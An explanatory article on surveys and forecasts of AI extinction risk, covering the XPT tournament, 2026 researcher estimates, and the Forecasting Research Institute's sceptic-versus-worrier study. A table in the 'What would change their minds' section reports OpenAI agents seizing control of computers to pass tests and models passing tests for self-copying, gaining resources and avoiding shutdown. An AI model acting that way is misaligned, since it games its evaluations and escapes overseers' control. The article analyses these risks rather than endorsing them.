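The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included a question on extinction alone. Its 80 experts and 89 superforecasters spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. The experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the superforecasters at 0.38 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that, for 2030, the superforecasters gave a 0.01 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.0001 per cent chance of extinction. They thought extinction a hundred times less likely than a catastrophe, so a survey's results depend heavily on which of the two it covers.

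Members of the public were even more sensitive to wording, perhaps because few people have a precise number in mind before somebody asks for one. Their median estimate of existential risk fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the organisers phrased the question differently.

Wording can also cause confusion in surveys of experienced forecasters. The expert panel asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the published report wrongly treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster might think rapid progress has a 40 per cent chance and would be obvious to everyone if it happened. The most likely share of votes for "rapid" would then be zero, so the forecaster could answer 0 per cent despite that 40 per cent chance.

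### Estimates from autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon set off the public argument in September when he resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on the early stages of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He warned that AI systems would soon "revolutionize any field overnight", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. This is very close to the claim Ball rejects most firmly. Evan Hubinger supported Coxon and gave an estimate of the risk, and other researchers gave their own estimates in the following weeks.

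| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction, with no date |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, with no date |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
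| Dean Ball, OpenAI | "Highly unlikely" in March, not likely in September | AI existential risk in March, the end of human existence in September |

Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high" in a video described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The estimates from Irving and Williams appear in the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

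These numbers are hard to compare. If the danger continued at Hubinger's minimum rate until 2100, it would add up to about 54 per cent, far above most estimates for the century, but he may well expect most of the danger to come in the next few years. Williams's figure assumes that governments and companies do nothing, so his overall estimate could be much lower.

One person's figures can vary widely depending on the outcome being estimated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, at 46 per cent. That figure comes from a 2023 post, in which he estimated the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that most people would die within those ten years at 20 per cent. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers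 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 and wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Ball's March wording, "highly unlikely", is also hard to translate into a number. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for probabilities of 10 to 20 per cent, which would fit Hubinger's estimate, but Ball almost certainly meant something lower. A researcher who gave the 2023 survey's median answer of 5 per cent could also call the outcome highly unlikely and still want far stronger precautions than Ball did in March.

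### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

If people disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two experts, and a worried group of 11 experts. The worried group's members were recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

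The sceptics and worriers spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worriers' fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Even that fall may not have been due to the discussion, because three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates said they did so after seeing policymakers and the public start to pay attention to the danger following the release of GPT-4.

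The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Billions of people living permanently under AI rule would not count. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected to this focus. He largely agreed with the worriers but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as other extremely bad outcomes.

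Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance does not explain the gap between them. Ignorance may explain more of the disagreement among AI researchers in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 78 per cent of experts agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. Learning about the idea might make people more worried, or already worried people might be more likely to read about it.

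Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90 per cent and the median worrier at 88 per cent. But the worriers expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Ball's position in March was similar to the sceptics', since he expected very intelligent machines but doubted that they could quickly take power.

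The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worriers started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the two groups' estimates were much closer, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worriers.

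### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's estimates. The sceptics mostly wanted to see demonstrations of danger, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment. One of the questions most likely to change both groups' estimates was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

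| Event | Whose view it would change | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Both | Partly happened: models pass many of the separate tests, but no published case shows one doing all of this against real resistance |
| AI does harm while seeking power | Mainly the sceptics | Partly happened: OpenAI's agents seized control of computers, but mainly in order to pass tests |
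| AI leads to new lethal technologies | Mainly the sceptics | No publicly known case |
| Alignment research succeeds | Mainly the worriers | Not yet: Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence |
| Respected peers change their minds | Both | Ball and some others have become more worried |

Even a clear answer to the question about METR would do little to settle the argument. The paper estimates that, on average, it would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In the paper's example of an informative event, a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent would move to 3.4 per cent if the event happened and 0.4 per cent if it didn't, and would still be far from the worriers.

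Ball, who was not part of the study, behaved much as its sceptics said they would. He began to warn publicly about loss of control only after a real break-in. He is an imperfect example because he had kept some of his worries private.

AI has also progressed faster than the superforecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament they gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won gold in July of that year. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so one miss proves little. But it is a reason to doubt the assumption of slow change, at least for software.

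The two groups also disagreed about how well society would respond, and the evidence on this is mixed. In June 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not meet the panel's definition because the models had already been released, but it showed that a government could act quickly.

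### What such numbers can show

A weather forecaster who says "10 per cent chance of rain" hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way. Suppose you think a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade and a 0.1 per cent chance are equally plausible estimates. Nobody could revise them after an extinction, and if humanity survives the decade, you should raise your confidence in the lower estimate only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

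Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject a question similar to the 2023 survey's. Their average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' average. Differences in wording and the gap of more than two years between the surveys may explain part of this. In the 2022 tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

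Experts' employers also make their estimates harder to interpret. Some people dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares and a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he gave up his job. People at AI companies also have strong reasons to play down the danger, especially if they own shares. Axios suggested that when people inside a laboratory say "10 per cent", they can just mean that they are extremely uncertain.

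The estimates are therefore poor measures of the danger, but they help show what people disagree about. In the 2023 study, the sceptics' and worriers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150, yet the two groups nearly agreed about how capable AI would become. Some sceptics also considered their own estimates alarmingly high. One thought the policies should be the same whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent.
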